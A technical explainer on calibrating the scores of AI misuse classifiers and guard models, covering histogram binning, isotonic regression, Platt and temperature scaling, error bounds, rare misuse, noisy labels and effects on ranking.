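# Histogram binning and other post-hoc calibration for misuse classifiers: effects on ranking and behaviour under distribution shift

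## Scores, probabilities and the methods that convert one into the other

Post-hoc calibration methods are statistical methods that convert a trained classifier's scores into probabilities without retraining it. They can be applied to misuse classifiers, which score how likely a request to an AI system, or the system's answer, is to be harmful or part of an attack. A safety filter then blocks the text, escalates it or lets it pass, depending on the score. The classifier is often a guard model, a language model fine-tuned for this task, such as Llama Guard or WildGuard.

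A misuse classifier's scores usually run from 0 to 1, like probabilities, but may not match the actual rate of misuse. For example, perhaps only 60% of the items that score 0.9 are misuse. To correct this, an engineer collects labelled examples that were not used in training (the calibration set) and uses them to fit a function from raw score to probability (the recalibration map). Histogram binning is the simplest such map. It divides the range of scores into bins and assigns every item in a bin the fraction of calibration examples in that bin that were misuse. Items in the same bin therefore get the same probability, so the filter can no longer rank them against each other. The probabilities are also based on past traffic, so they may become inaccurate if attackers or ordinary users change their behaviour.

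A guard model produces text, so getting a score out of it takes an extra step. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, take the model's logits for the two verdict words, such as "safe" and "unsafe". (Logits are the raw numbers from which a language model computes the probability of each possible next word.) They then renormalise over those two words alone:

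p = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_unsafe) + exp(z_safe))

The score depends only on the difference between the two logits. A difference of 4 gives a score of 0.98, regardless of the logits for other words in the vocabulary. Nothing in this calculation ties 0.98 to a real-world frequency. Liu and colleagues excluded commercial moderation services from their tests because one cannot simply read those services' scores as probabilities.

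### What a probability is good for

The main use is setting the threshold. Say that blocking a harmless request costs C_alarm and that letting a harmful one through costs C_miss. If an item has probability p of being misuse, blocking it costs (1 − p) × C_alarm on average and passing it costs p × C_miss. Blocking is therefore cheaper whenever

p > C_alarm / (C_alarm + C_miss).

If a miss is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold on a calibrated probability is 1/21, a little under 0.05. If that ratio changes, the operator can calculate the new threshold, a convenience that Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) stress in their survey *Classifier Calibration*. With an uncalibrated score, the operator has to search for a good threshold on labelled data, and search again after every change.

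A ranking is also not enough when the consequences of an error differ from item to item. *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers* (Zadrozny and Elkan, 2001) uses the example of a charity that paid 68 cents for each letter asking a past donor for money. A letter is worth sending if the probability of a gift, times its likely size, exceeds 68 cents. Each donor therefore has a separate threshold, and a person who is less likely to give may still be the better prospect because the gift would be larger. A filter that uses one classifier for both insults and weapons questions has the same problem, because the two differ in how much harm a missed item could do.

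Probabilities also help decide which items to send to human review. If a miss still costs 20, a false alarm costs 1, and an always-correct human check costs 0.2, passing an item unchecked has the lowest expected cost when p is below 0.01. Blocking it unchecked has the lowest expected cost when p is above 0.8, and items in between go to a reviewer. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, describe the same arrangement in medicine, with a doctor taking over when a diagnostic network's confidence is low. If the scores used as p are too high or too low, the wrong items go to review.

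Calibrated probabilities also let an operator estimate how much misuse there is without labelling any requests. If the probabilities for ten thousand requests sum to 130, about 130 of those requests are misuse. Calibration makes the outputs of two classifiers comparable as well, because 0.3 means the same thing from either one.

The older way of describing a filter, by its error rates, still applies. The false-positive rate is the share of benign items that the filter flags, and the detection rate is the share of misuse that it flags. A threshold and the two rates that result from it make up an operating point. To work out how likely a flagged item is to be misuse, one also needs the base rate, which is the share of misuse in the traffic. Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are misuse, and a filter has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 90 misuse requests and 999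 benign ones, so a flagged request has about an 8% chance of being misuse. At a base rate of one in ten, that chance would be about 91%.

### Calibration and ranking are separate

A classifier is calibrated if, for every probability p it assigns, a fraction p of the items assigned that probability are positive, which here means misuse. Formally, E[Y | h(X)] = h(X), where h(X) is the prediction and Y is 1 for misuse and 0 otherwise. Calibration concerns long-run frequencies, so it can't be judged from a single prediction. The idea comes from meteorology, and Silva Filho and colleagues reprint a 1920 table comparing 123 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. Fifteen of the forecasts gave a 40% to 49% chance of rain, and it rained after eight of them (53%).

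Ranking depends only on the order of the scores. Its usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive item scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Squaring or halving every score does not change the AUROC, so it cannot distinguish scores that only rank well from scores that are also good probabilities. Zadrozny and Elkan declined to use it for this reason.

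If misuse makes up 2% of traffic, a classifier that returns 0.02 for every input has an AUROC of 0.5 but is perfectly calibrated, as Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017) point out about such constant predictions in *Beta calibration*. *Labels in Extremes* (2024) calls such a classifier calibrated "but of little use". Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, compared 21 classifiers on tabular data, including one that always predicts the average. That classifier had the best average rank of all 21 on a calibration measure of the same family as those below.

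The opposite case is a classifier that gives every benign item a score between 0.90 and 0.94 and every misuse item a score between 0.95 and 0.99. Its AUROC is 1, but a filter that treats the scores as probabilities and blocks above 0.05 will block all traffic. This fault is much easier to fix than the constant classifier's, because a threshold at 0.945 makes the filter perfect. No post-processing of the constant classifier's scores will help, since a recalibration map takes only the score as input and cannot separate two items with the same score. The constant classifier lacks sharpness, the degree to which outcome frequencies differ between its predictions.

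The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average of (p − y)² over all items, where y is 1 for misuse and 0 for benign, so lower is better. (Brier's original version is twice this.) Silva Filho and colleagues show how it splits into calibration loss and refinement loss. Calibration loss is the average squared gap between each prediction and the frequency of positives among the items that received it. Refinement loss is what remains when every prediction equals that frequency, and it is large when positives and negatives receive the same predictions. The constant classifier has no calibration loss, and its refinement loss is 0.02 × 0.98, or 0.0196. That looks like an excellent Brier score, so when misuse is rare, a Brier score is of little use without the constant classifier's score for comparison.

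The most common measure of calibration alone is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One divides the predictions into bins, takes the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the items:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × | frequency_b − average prediction_b |

The maximum calibration error, or MCE, is the largest gap between a predicted probability and the true frequency. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, give an example with only two predictions. Nine items in ten receive a prediction of 0.2 but have a true frequency of 0.3, and the rest receive 0.8 but have a true frequency of 0.6. The ECE is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.11, and the MCE is 0.2. In this example, the MCE is the relevant measure for a filter that acts only on high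 scores, because the ECE gives the error at 0.8 a weight of only 0.1.

### Two quantities under one name

Papers use the name ECE for two different measures. The first compares the predicted probability of the positive class with the share of positives. Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014) use this definition in *Binary Classifier Calibration*, with ten bins. The second compares the model's confidence in whichever label it chose with how often that label was correct. Guo and colleagues use this second version, as do Liu and colleagues for guard models, although both papers credit the measure to Naeini's group. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) notes that most works call the confidence version "ECE", while some call it "top-label-ECE", a name the paper itself uses for a stricter measure. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration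 metrics* (2025) also calls the confidence version "top-label classification error".

With two classes, the chosen label always has a confidence of at least 0.5, so the bins below 0.5 stay empty (*An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, 2025). A misuse score of 0.2 becomes a confidence of 0.8 in "benign" and lands in the same bin as a misuse score of 0.8, so errors in the two groups can cancel. Suppose that 100 requests score 0.2 and 30 of them are misuse, while another 100 score 0.8 and 90 of them are misuse. The scores understate the probability of misuse by 0.1 in both groups, so the ECE computed on that probability is 0.1. But all 200 requests have a confidence of 0.8, and the label is right for 70 + 90 = 160 of them, so the ECE computed on confidence is zero. An operator who added up the scores would expect 100 misuse requests, but there are 120.

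Silva Filho and colleagues describe the two definitions of calibration, one for confidence and one for the probability of misuse, as equivalent when there are only two classes. That holds if items predicted "misuse" and items predicted "benign" are checked separately. The usual formula for confidence ECE pools them, so errors in the two groups can cancel. With matching bins, the confidence ECE can therefore never exceed the ECE for the probability of misuse. A guard model with a high confidence ECE is at least that badly calibrated for misuse, but one with a low confidence ECE may still be poorly calibrated for misuse.

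When a classifier scores several categories of harm at once, the scores within each category can be calibrated even though the highest score for each item is not. *Labels in Extremes* shows this with a counterexample. A filter that acts on the highest score therefore needs a calibration check on that score.

### Histogram binning

Zadrozny and Elkan introduced binning as a recalibration method to address a fault in the naive Bayes classifier. The classifier multiplies the evidence from each attribute of an item as if the attributes were independent. In real data, attributes tend to overlap, so the classifier counts the same evidence several times and its scores end up too close to 0 or 1. Kull and colleagues give the extreme case, in which one well-calibrated attribute appears in k identical copies. If a single copy gives a probability of x, naive Bayes returns x^k / (x^k + (1 − x)^k). With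 three copies, 0.8 becomes 0.985 and 0.3 becomes 0.073. The items stay in the same order, so naive Bayes can rank them well even when its probabilities are poor.

Zadrozny and Elkan's remedy was to sort the examples by score, divide them into ten bins of equal size, and replace each score with the share of positives in its bin. This improved the estimates for the charity's donors a good deal. The number of bins has to be small, because otherwise each share is based on too few examples and becomes noisy. But with few bins, they wrote, binning reduces the resolution of the estimates, meaning their "degree of detail", and items in the same bin lose their order. They filled the bins from the classifier's own training data, which they considered safe for naive Bayes, but they advised holding out separate data for most other learners.

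As an algorithm, with n labelled examples and B bins, it runs as follows.

1. Score every example in the calibration set.
2. Choose the bin edges. Equal-width bins cut the range from 0 to 1 into B intervals of the same length. Equal-mass bins put the edges where each bin receives n/B examples.
3. For each bin, compute the share of its examples that are misuse.
4. Give each new item the share that belongs to the bin its score falls in.

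Gupta and Ramdas use a variant of equal-mass histogram binning that leaves out the examples marking the bin edges when calculating each bin's share of positives. Their proofs depend on this exclusion, but it barely changes the resulting probabilities.

Twelve items are enough to show how the method works and how it goes wrong. The table lists them by score, with the probabilities from three maps: two kinds of binning, each with four bins, and isotonic regression, in the last column.

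| Item | Score | Misuse? | Equal-width bins | Equal-mass bins | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.01 | no | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.02 | no | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0.03 | no | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| d | 0.10 | yes | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.30 | no | 0 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| f | 0.65 | yes | 1 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| g | 0.85 | no | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| h | 0.90 | no | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
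| i | 0.95 | yes | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| j | 0.97 | yes | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| k | 0.98 | no | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| l | 0.99 | yes | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1 |

With equal widths, the edges fall at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The first bin holds a to d, one of which is misuse, so it returns 0.25. The second and third bins hold one item each and return 0 and 1. The top bin holds half the data and returns 0.5. A new request with a score of 0.65 would therefore get a misuse probability of 1, and one with a score of 0.99 would get 0.5. Guard models are prone to this problem because, as Liu and colleagues found, their scores cluster near the ends of the range.

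Equal-mass binning puts three items in each bin, with edges somewhere between c and d, f and g, and i and j. The shares are 0, 2/3, 1/3 and 2/3. No bin now contains only one item, but the second bin's share is higher than the third's, so the map reverses the classifier's order between them. Histogram binning allows such reversals. With three items per bin, this one is almost certainly noise, but with three hundred it might be a real defect of the classifier.

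The same twelve items, five misuse and seven benign, form 35 pairs of one misuse and one benign item. The misuse item has the higher raw score in 26 of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.74. If the raw scores are read as probabilities of misuse, their ECE is 0.34 with equal-width bins and 0.30 with equal-mass bins, because ECE depends on the bins as well as the classifier. Their Brier score is 0.29. Assigning every item the base rate of 5/12 would give 0.24, so the raw scores are worse than a constant as probabilities, even though they rank items better than chance. Equal-mass binning lowers the Brier score to 0.17 and the ECE to zero, but both results are optimistic because the calibration map was fitted and evaluated on the same twelve items. A fair evaluation requires labelled items that were not used to fit the map.

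### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression starts from the belief that the classifier has the order right. Among all functions that never decrease as the score rises, it picks the one with the smallest squared error on the calibration set. The standard way to find it is to pool adjacent violators:

1. Sort the examples by score and make each one a block, with the value 1 for misuse and 0 for benign.
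2. Move from left to right. Whenever a block has a higher value than the next one, merge the two and give the merged block the average of its labels.
3. After each merger, look back. If the block to the left is now higher than the merged one, merge again.
4. Stop when the values never fall.

Of the twelve items, a, b and c stay at 0. Item d has the value 1 and e has 0, so they merge at 1/2. Items f and g also have the values 1 and 0 and merge at 1/2. The two blocks are equal, so there is no violation. Item h has the value 0, so it merges with f and g at 1/3. This is below the 1/2 of d and e, so all five items from d to h merge at 2/5. Items j and k merge at 1/2, which is below i's value of 1, so the three merge at 2/3. Item l stays at 1.

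Isotonic regression also produces a set of bins, and Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues describe it as binning in which the data determine the edges and the number of items in each bin. The inversion between the middle bins is gone, and the Brier score on the twelve items is 0.16. The weak point is the top bin, which assigns a misuse probability of 1 to any score of 0.99 or more on the basis of one example. Kull and colleagues warn that isotonic regression tends to overfit small datasets, as it does here in the top bin.

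### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

Platt scaling gives up flexibility for stability. It assumes that the map is an S-shaped logistic curve and fits two numbers, a and b:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·z + b)))

Here z is the classifier's score and q is the new probability. The fit minimises the log-loss, which is −ln q for a misuse item and −ln(1 − q) for a benign one. A small calibration set is enough because all the examples are used to estimate the same two parameters. Kull and colleagues show that the curve is exactly right when the scores within each class follow a normal distribution and the two distributions have the same variance. The slope a is then the difference between the two class means divided by that variance. When the scores are distributed differently, using the fitted curve can be worse than making no correction.

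The effect of Platt scaling depends on what is used as z, and papers differ. If z is a score between 0 and 1, no choice of a and b leaves every score unchanged, so Platt scaling will make a calibrated classifier less well calibrated. The curve also has the wrong shape for overconfident scores, since it pushes values away from the middle when they need to move towards it. If z is the logit, the logarithm of the odds, neither problem arises, because a = 1 and b = 0 leave the score unchanged and an a below 1 moves extreme scores towards the middle. Guo and colleagues apply Platt scaling to the logit. For a guard model, z is the difference between the "unsafe" and "safe" logits.

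Temperature scaling is simpler still. It divides all the logits by one number T, the temperature, which is again chosen to minimise log-loss. With two classes, this is Platt scaling on the logit with a = 1/T and b = 0. A temperature of 2 then takes the square root of the odds, so a score of 0.98 (odds of 49 to 1) becomes 0.875 (odds of 7 to 1). Temperatures above 1 move scores toward 0.5, and temperatures below 1 move them toward 0 or 1.

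Both curves are strictly increasing when a is positive, so they leave the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, whereas binning and isotonic regression create ties. Temperature scaling cannot change a score of 0.5, which represents even odds, whatever the value of T. If a guard model's scores are too high overall, so that only one in ten of the items it scores at 0.5 is misuse, temperature scaling cannot correct the error at that score, but the shift b in Platt scaling can, as can binning.

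## What is proved about calibration error

All of these methods fit a map to a limited number of labelled examples, so their probabilities are always somewhat wrong. For histogram binning, an upper limit on the error can be calculated in advance from the number of calibration examples n, the number of bins B, and δ, the accepted chance of drawing a calibration set for which the limit fails.

### The basic bound

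Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum calibration error after histogram binning is at most

√(2B ln(2B/δ) / n).

The proof first uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent yes-or-no outcomes is likely to stray from the true rate. If a bin holds m calibration examples, the probability that its share of misuse is off by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2mε²). With equal-mass bins, m is n/B. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of the B bins is off by more than ε is at most B times the single-bin bound, or 2B exp(−2nε²/B). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives a limit on the worst bin's error that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

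With ten bins and δ = 0.05, the published formula gives 0.35 for 1,000 examples, 0.11 for 10,000 and 0.035 for 100,000. These figures are twice as large as necessary because the exponent is loosened partway through the proof. The two steps above give √(B ln(2B/δ) / (2n)), which is 0.055 for 10,000 examples and 0.017 for 100,000. Under both formulas, halving the bound takes four times as much data.

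Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues also prove that the ECE shrinks in proportion to √(B/n). This rate has no logarithm because the ECE is an average, which can be small even if one bin has a large error. In both results, the error grows with the number of bins.

The proof assumes that the bin edges were fixed before seeing the data, so it doesn't cover ordinary histogram binning, where the edges come from the same examples as the shares. In 2021 Gupta and Ramdas wrote that nobody had yet shown a finite-sample guarantee for the original method.

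### Using the same examples twice

Gupta and Ramdas distinguish two guarantees. Marginal calibration means that a random new item receives a probability within ε of the true frequency, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of both the item and the calibration set. Conditional calibration means that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set alone, every probability the map can return is within ε of the true frequency.

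An operator whose safety filter acts on one end of the scale needs the conditional guarantee. Suppose a map has ten bins, each with a tenth of the traffic, and nine are accurate while the top one is badly wrong. Only one item in ten gets a bad probability, so the map still meets a marginal guarantee with δ = 0.1. But the filter may block only the items in the top bin.

Before 2021, the proofs avoided reusing data by splitting the calibration set, with one part to set the bin edges and the other to estimate the shares. Gupta and Ramdas calculated that, with ten bins and δ = 0.1, this approach needed about 17,500 examples for a marginal guarantee of 0.1, roughly 8,000 for the edges and 9,500 for the shares. This assumes that a constant in the proof could be lowered to 100, but the proof requires it to be at least 2,000. With the proven constant, the edges alone would require about 166,000 examples.

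Gupta and Ramdas show that the split is unnecessary. Take 2,001 examples and two bins, with the edge at the middle score. Once that score is known, the only thing settled about the other examples is that 1,000 of them lie below it and 1,000 above. The 1,000 below are otherwise just like fresh items drawn at random from those that score under the edge, and their labels are independent draws at that bin's true rate. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to them as it would to new data. The one exception is the example at the edge, whose score is no longer random, so its label is left out. With B bins this costs B − 1 labels, and the conditional guarantee becomes

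ε = √( ln(2B/δ) / (2(⌊n/B⌋ − 1)) ),

where ⌊n/B⌋ is n/B rounded down. Keeping the edge examples, as Zadrozny and Elkan did, adds at most 1/⌊n/B⌋ to the error, or 0.001 for 10,000 examples in ten bins.

With ten bins and δ = 0.1, about 2,900 examples are now enough for the conditional guarantee of 0.1, and about 1,500 for the marginal one. On a dataset of credit-card defaults, Gupta and Ramdas reached the marginal target with only 500. The formula can also be used to plan how many examples to label. With ten bins and δ = 0.05, about 12,000 examples are enough for a worst-bin error of 0.05, about 33,000 for 0.03, and about 300,000 for 0.01. Gupta and Ramdas also supply the constant for the ECE that was missing earlier. The average ECE over calibration sets is at most √(B/(2n)), which is 0.022 for 10,000 examples in ten bins.

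The argument has two conditions that are easy to break in practice. The bin edges must depend on the scores alone, so an engineer who tries several binnings and keeps the one that looks best on the labels loses the guarantee. The scores must also all differ, but a guard model can give many items a score that rounds to exactly 0 or 1. Gupta and Ramdas break such ties by adding a tiny random number to each score.

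### Why fitted curves have no such guarantee

These bounds are distribution-free, meaning they hold whatever the relationship between score and misuse. *Distribution-free binary classification* (Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2020) proves that only maps with a countable set of separate output values can have a useful guarantee of this kind. Platt scaling, temperature scaling and beta calibration (a three-parameter relative of Platt scaling) cannot have one, because they are one-to-one and turn a continuous range of scores into a continuous range of probabilities.

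Under a one-to-one map, two items share a new probability only if they had the same raw score, so a guarantee about each new probability is also a guarantee about the misuse rate at each raw score. But when scores are continuous, a calibration set contains at most one label for any score, and usually none for the score of the next item.

Two imaginary cases show why a one-to-one map can't guarantee a small calibration error. In the first, half the items at every score are misuse. In the second, the items at any one score are either all misuse or all benign, and each kind of score makes up half of every interval, however small. A calibration set from either case looks like a series of coin flips, so no amount of data can distinguish them, even though the right probability is 0.5 in the first case and 0 or 1 in the second. Gupta and colleagues show that an error guarantee for a one-to-one map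 can never fall below (0.5 − δ)/2, which is 0.2 when δ = 0.1. Binning avoids this limit because it estimates only the average rate of misuse across a bin, which is 0.5 in both cases.

The theorem means that any guarantee for Platt scaling has to come from an assumption about the data, for example that the misuse rate changes smoothly with the score. It is not evidence that Platt scaling works badly, because real guard models are unlikely to behave like the second case. Binning has a guarantee without such an assumption, but that guarantee is weaker because the misuse rate may vary a good deal within a bin.

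*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) shows that for any choice of bins there are data on which a continuous classifier's measured calibration error is zero and its true error is at least 0.49. In the construction, all scores lie close to 0.5, and within each bin the items in roughly the lower half are all positive and those in the upper half all negative. The bin's average score therefore matches its fraction of positives, even though every score is wrong by almost 0.5. The paper also proves that binning a classifier's outputs can only lower its true calibration error or leave it unchanged, so an ECE computed with bins tends to underestimate the error of a continuous classifier. On real data, an image classifier recalibrated with Platt scaling had a measured error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the error was at least twice that.

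### Fitting a curve and then binning it

Kumar and colleagues' answer is to combine the two approaches in a method they call scaling-binning:

1. Fit a curve, such as Platt scaling, to the first part of the calibration set.
2. Use the second part to choose equal-mass bins for the curve's outputs.
3. Use the third part to find the curve's average output in each bin, and return that average for every item in the bin.

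In step 3, ordinary histogram binning would return the share of positive labels. That share is noisy because each label is 0 or 1. The curve's outputs within a bin are usually close together, so a few of them give a stable average. Up to constants and logarithms, the number of examples needed for an error of ε falls from B/ε² to B + 1/ε². With ten bins and ε = 0.03, those expressions are about 11,100 and 1,120. Only the first step uses labels, so a filter's operator could run the other two on unlabelled traffic.

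The price is a set of assumptions about the curve. The family of curves must have a fixed number of parameters, a unique best fit and enough smoothness for the fit to settle down as data accumulate, and each curve must be one-to-one. Even then, the guarantee is relative to the best curve in the family:

(error)² ≤ 2 × (error of the best curve)² + ε².

The bound applies to the root-mean-square error over all items, so it gives no separate guarantee for the top bin. If the best logistic curve has an error of 0.05, the bound never falls below 0.071, however much data there is. Gupta and Ramdas point out that for some distributions every one-to-one curve is badly calibrated, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. The theorem also does not specify its constant, so one cannot use it to calculate a sample size.

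Scaling-binning does ensure that the result can be checked, because the final map returns only B different values. The obvious estimate of calibration error uses the squared gap between prediction and observed frequency in each bin, but chance variation in the frequencies makes these gaps look larger. For a perfectly calibrated map whose bins have true rates near 0.5, tested on 100 items per bin, the expected squared gap is 0.25/100, so the map appears to have an error of about 0.05. Kumar and colleagues recommend subtracting an estimate of this noise from each bin's squared gap, a correction that meteorologists had already worked out, and prove that the number of test examples needed then grows with √B instead of B.

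Isotonic regression falls between the two groups. Its output is a step function, so the impossibility theorem does not rule out a guarantee. But its bins depend on the labels, so Gupta and Ramdas's argument does not cover it. The known guarantees are asymptotic, as *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes. They describe how fast the error shrinks but do not bound it for a given calibration set. According to *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction* (van der Laan and Alaa, 2025), the root-mean-square error falls as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times the data, compared with roughly four times for binning with a fixed number of bins.

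### When misuse is rare

An error bound of 0.03 is acceptable in a bin where half the items are misuse, but useless in a bin where the true rate is 0.005, because the estimate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.035. In the earlier example of human review, passing an item unchecked was the cheapest choice only below 0.01, and a bound of 0.03 is too loose to determine whether the bin's true rate is below that threshold. Reducing the bound to 0.001 for ten bins would take about 30 million labelled examples.

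The classifier's raw scores may also be worst calibrated when positives are rare. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) finds that, for one standard type of classifier, predicted probabilities become more inflated as positives become rarer in the training data.

Much of the difficulty comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the worst case, a true rate of 0.5. Outcomes vary far less when the rate is near 0 or 1. At a rate of 0.005, the standard deviation of a single label is 0.07, compared with 0.5 in the worst case. Gupta and colleagues take advantage of this with an empirical Bernstein bound, which uses the variance V of the labels observed in a bin of m examples:

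|estimate − true rate| ≤ √(2V ln(3B/δ) / m) + 3 ln(3B/δ) / m.

If a bin contains no misuse, V is zero and only the second term remains, which shrinks as 1/m instead of 1/√m.

Exact binomial limits, which Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934, do better still. Suppose none of the 1,000 calibration examples in a bin is misuse. If the true rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^1000, which falls to 5% when p is 0.003. So with 95% confidence, the true rate is no higher than 0.003. When a bin contains no misuse, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of examples. Covering all ten bins at once requires a higher confidence level for each bin, which widens the limits. The table gives each method's range for the true rate, with ten bins and a 5% chance that any of the ten ranges is wrong.

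| Misuse found in the bin | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 1,000 | 0 to 0.055 | 0 to 0.019 | 0 to 0.006 |
| 5 of 1,000 | 0 to 0.060 | 0 to 0.032 | 0.0009 to 0.015 |
| 50 of 10,000 | 0 to 0.022 | 0.0006 to 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.007 |

With 5 misuse items in 1,000, even the exact range includes 0.01, so the operator still doesn't know whether the bin needs review. With 50 in 10,000, the exact range is entirely below 0.01, but the Hoeffding range still extends above it. Gupta and Ramdas tried exact limits instead of Hoeffding's on the credit data and got nearly identical results, but defaults are far more common in that data than misuse is in most traffic.

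When an outcome is rare, the relative error in its estimated rate depends mainly on the number of positives in the sample. Estimating a misuse rate to within about 20% of its value takes around 100 misuse examples, which at a rate of 0.005 means labelling 20,000 items from a single bin. If the bin edges are already fixed, an operator can label more items from the bins near a threshold and fewer from the rest, provided that the items within each bin are chosen at random.

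The limits above assume a sample size chosen in advance. Someone who checks the range after every batch of labels, and stops once it is narrow enough, has more chances to stop when the range misses the true misuse rate. Gupta and colleagues give a version that remains valid however often someone checks. For a bin with no misuse in 1,000 examples, its upper limit is about 0.038, twice that of their ordinary bound.

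Venn calibration, the subject of van der Laan and Alaa's paper, instead expresses the uncertainty by computing the bin's share of misuse twice for each new item, once as if the item were benign and once as if it were misuse. In the twelve-item example, the top equal-mass bin held two misuse items out of three, so a new item there would get the pair 2/4 and 3/4. The value computed with the item's true label is perfectly calibrated on average over calibration sets, even small ones. But nobody knows in advance which value that is, and the bin's true rate can fall outside the pair. A bin with no misuse in 1,000 examples gives 0 and 0.001, yet a bin with a true rate of 0.002 would produce such a sample about one time in seven.

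### When the labels are wrong

So far, the labels in the calibration set have been correct. People disagree about what counts as misuse, though, and sometimes they simply make mistakes. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, work out what this does to binning. Let a be the probability that a labeller marks a benign item as misuse, and b the probability that the labeller recognises real misuse. If the true misuse rate in a bin is r, the expected share of misuse labels is

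a + (b − a) × r.

If a labeller has a = 0.02 and b = 0.9, a bin with a true misuse rate of 0.9 has an expected share of "misuse" labels of 0.81, which is a modest error. A bin with a true rate of 0.005 has an expected share of 0.024, almost five times too high, because most of its "misuse" labels are false alarms. No bin can have an expected share below 0.02. More examples make the estimate converge on the biased share, not the true rate, and a majority vote among several labellers generally leaves some of the bias.

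If a and b are known, the formula can be reversed. Subtracting a from the observed share and dividing by b − a recovers the true rate on average, and any result outside the range from 0 to 1 is moved to the nearer end. For this corrected version, Hanada and Futami prove a bound on the ECE:

ECE ≤ d + (1/(b − a) + 1) × √(2(B ln 2 + ln(4/δ)) / n),

where d is the larger of the errors in a and b, divided by b − a. (This is the case of one labeller, with a and b standing for their estimated values in the denominators.) With ten bins, 10,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and the labeller above, the second term is about 0.10. Much of that is looseness in the bound, since perfect labels would still give 0.095.

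The first term is a bigger problem for rare misuse, because it does not shrink as the calibration set grows. If the labellers' false-alarm rate a is estimated at 0.03 but is really 0.02, every corrected share in the low bins is too low by about 0.01, and a true rate of 0.005 is estimated as zero. Correcting such a bin would require knowing a to within about 0.001.

Hanada and Futami can estimate a and b from how often labellers agree, without any labels known to be correct. Three labellers are enough, or two if the high-scoring and low-scoring items contain different shares of misuse. This requires labellers to make mistakes independently, which is doubtful when they all follow the same guidelines. The correction also assumes that the error rates are the same at every score. This is doubtful too, because borderline requests are harder to label and probably receive middling scores more often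 than clear cases do.

When the assumptions hold, correcting for labelling errors greatly reduces calibration error. Hanada and Futami trained classifiers on four tabular datasets, then recalibrated them using labels with simulated errors. On an income dataset, binning with the uncorrected labels raised the ECE from 0.066 to 0.092, while the corrected version lowered it to 0.008. On mortgage data, the ECE rose from 0.064 to 0.114 without the correction and fell to 0.008 with it. Uncorrected binning made calibration worse on three of the four datasets and barely changed it on the fourth.

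Their test with real human labels, on images of animals and vehicles, shows how such a failure can go unnoticed. Fitting the bins to the average label cut the ECE from 0.028 to 0.005 when it was measured against the same kind of label, but calibration got worse when measured against the dataset's reference labels. A team that uses the same labellers to fit and evaluate a recalibration map could therefore see an improvement that isn't there.

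### One distribution

All of these proofs assume that the calibration examples and the deployed traffic come from the same distribution, and nearly all of them assume that the examples are independent. (Venn calibration needs only exchangeability, meaning that the order of the examples carries no information.)

Attack datasets can easily violate the independence assumption. If the 1,000 calibration prompts in a bin are 20 attacks, each rewritten 50 times, and all versions of an attack have the same label, the bin contains only 20 independent labels. Hoeffding's limit for that bin, at 95% confidence, is then 0.30 instead of 0.04. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) extends the per-bin bounds to dependent labels, in its case those of neighbouring pixels in an image, by including the strength of the dependence in the calculation. If the misuse rate within a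 bin differs between the calibration data and deployed traffic, the bounds above place no limit on the error in deployment, however large the calibration set.

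## What is proved about ranking power

Histogram binning loses some ranking power, because a filter can't rank items in the same bin against each other. Some recalibration maps lose none, and there is a proven limit on how much histogram binning can lose.

### Curves keep the order

If a map h is strictly increasing, h(s) > h(t) exactly when s > t, so every pair of items keeps its order and the AUROC stays the same. *proxymate* (2026) gives this proof and concludes that a classifier that ranks badly needs retraining or replacement, since such a map cannot improve its ranking either.

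Temperature scaling of a two-verdict score and Platt scaling with a positive slope both leave the ranking unchanged. A slope of zero would give every item the same probability, and a negative slope would reverse the ranking. The fit produces a negative slope only if misuse items in the calibration set have a lower average score than benign ones, which would point to a much bigger problem than poor calibration.

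Temperature scaling can change the ranking when there are three or more verdicts. Suppose a guard model gives one request logits of 2, 0 and 0, and another request logits of 2, 1 and −10, with the "unsafe" logit first. The probabilities of "unsafe" are 0.79 and 0.73. At a temperature of 10 they become 0.38 and 0.45, so the second request ranks higher.

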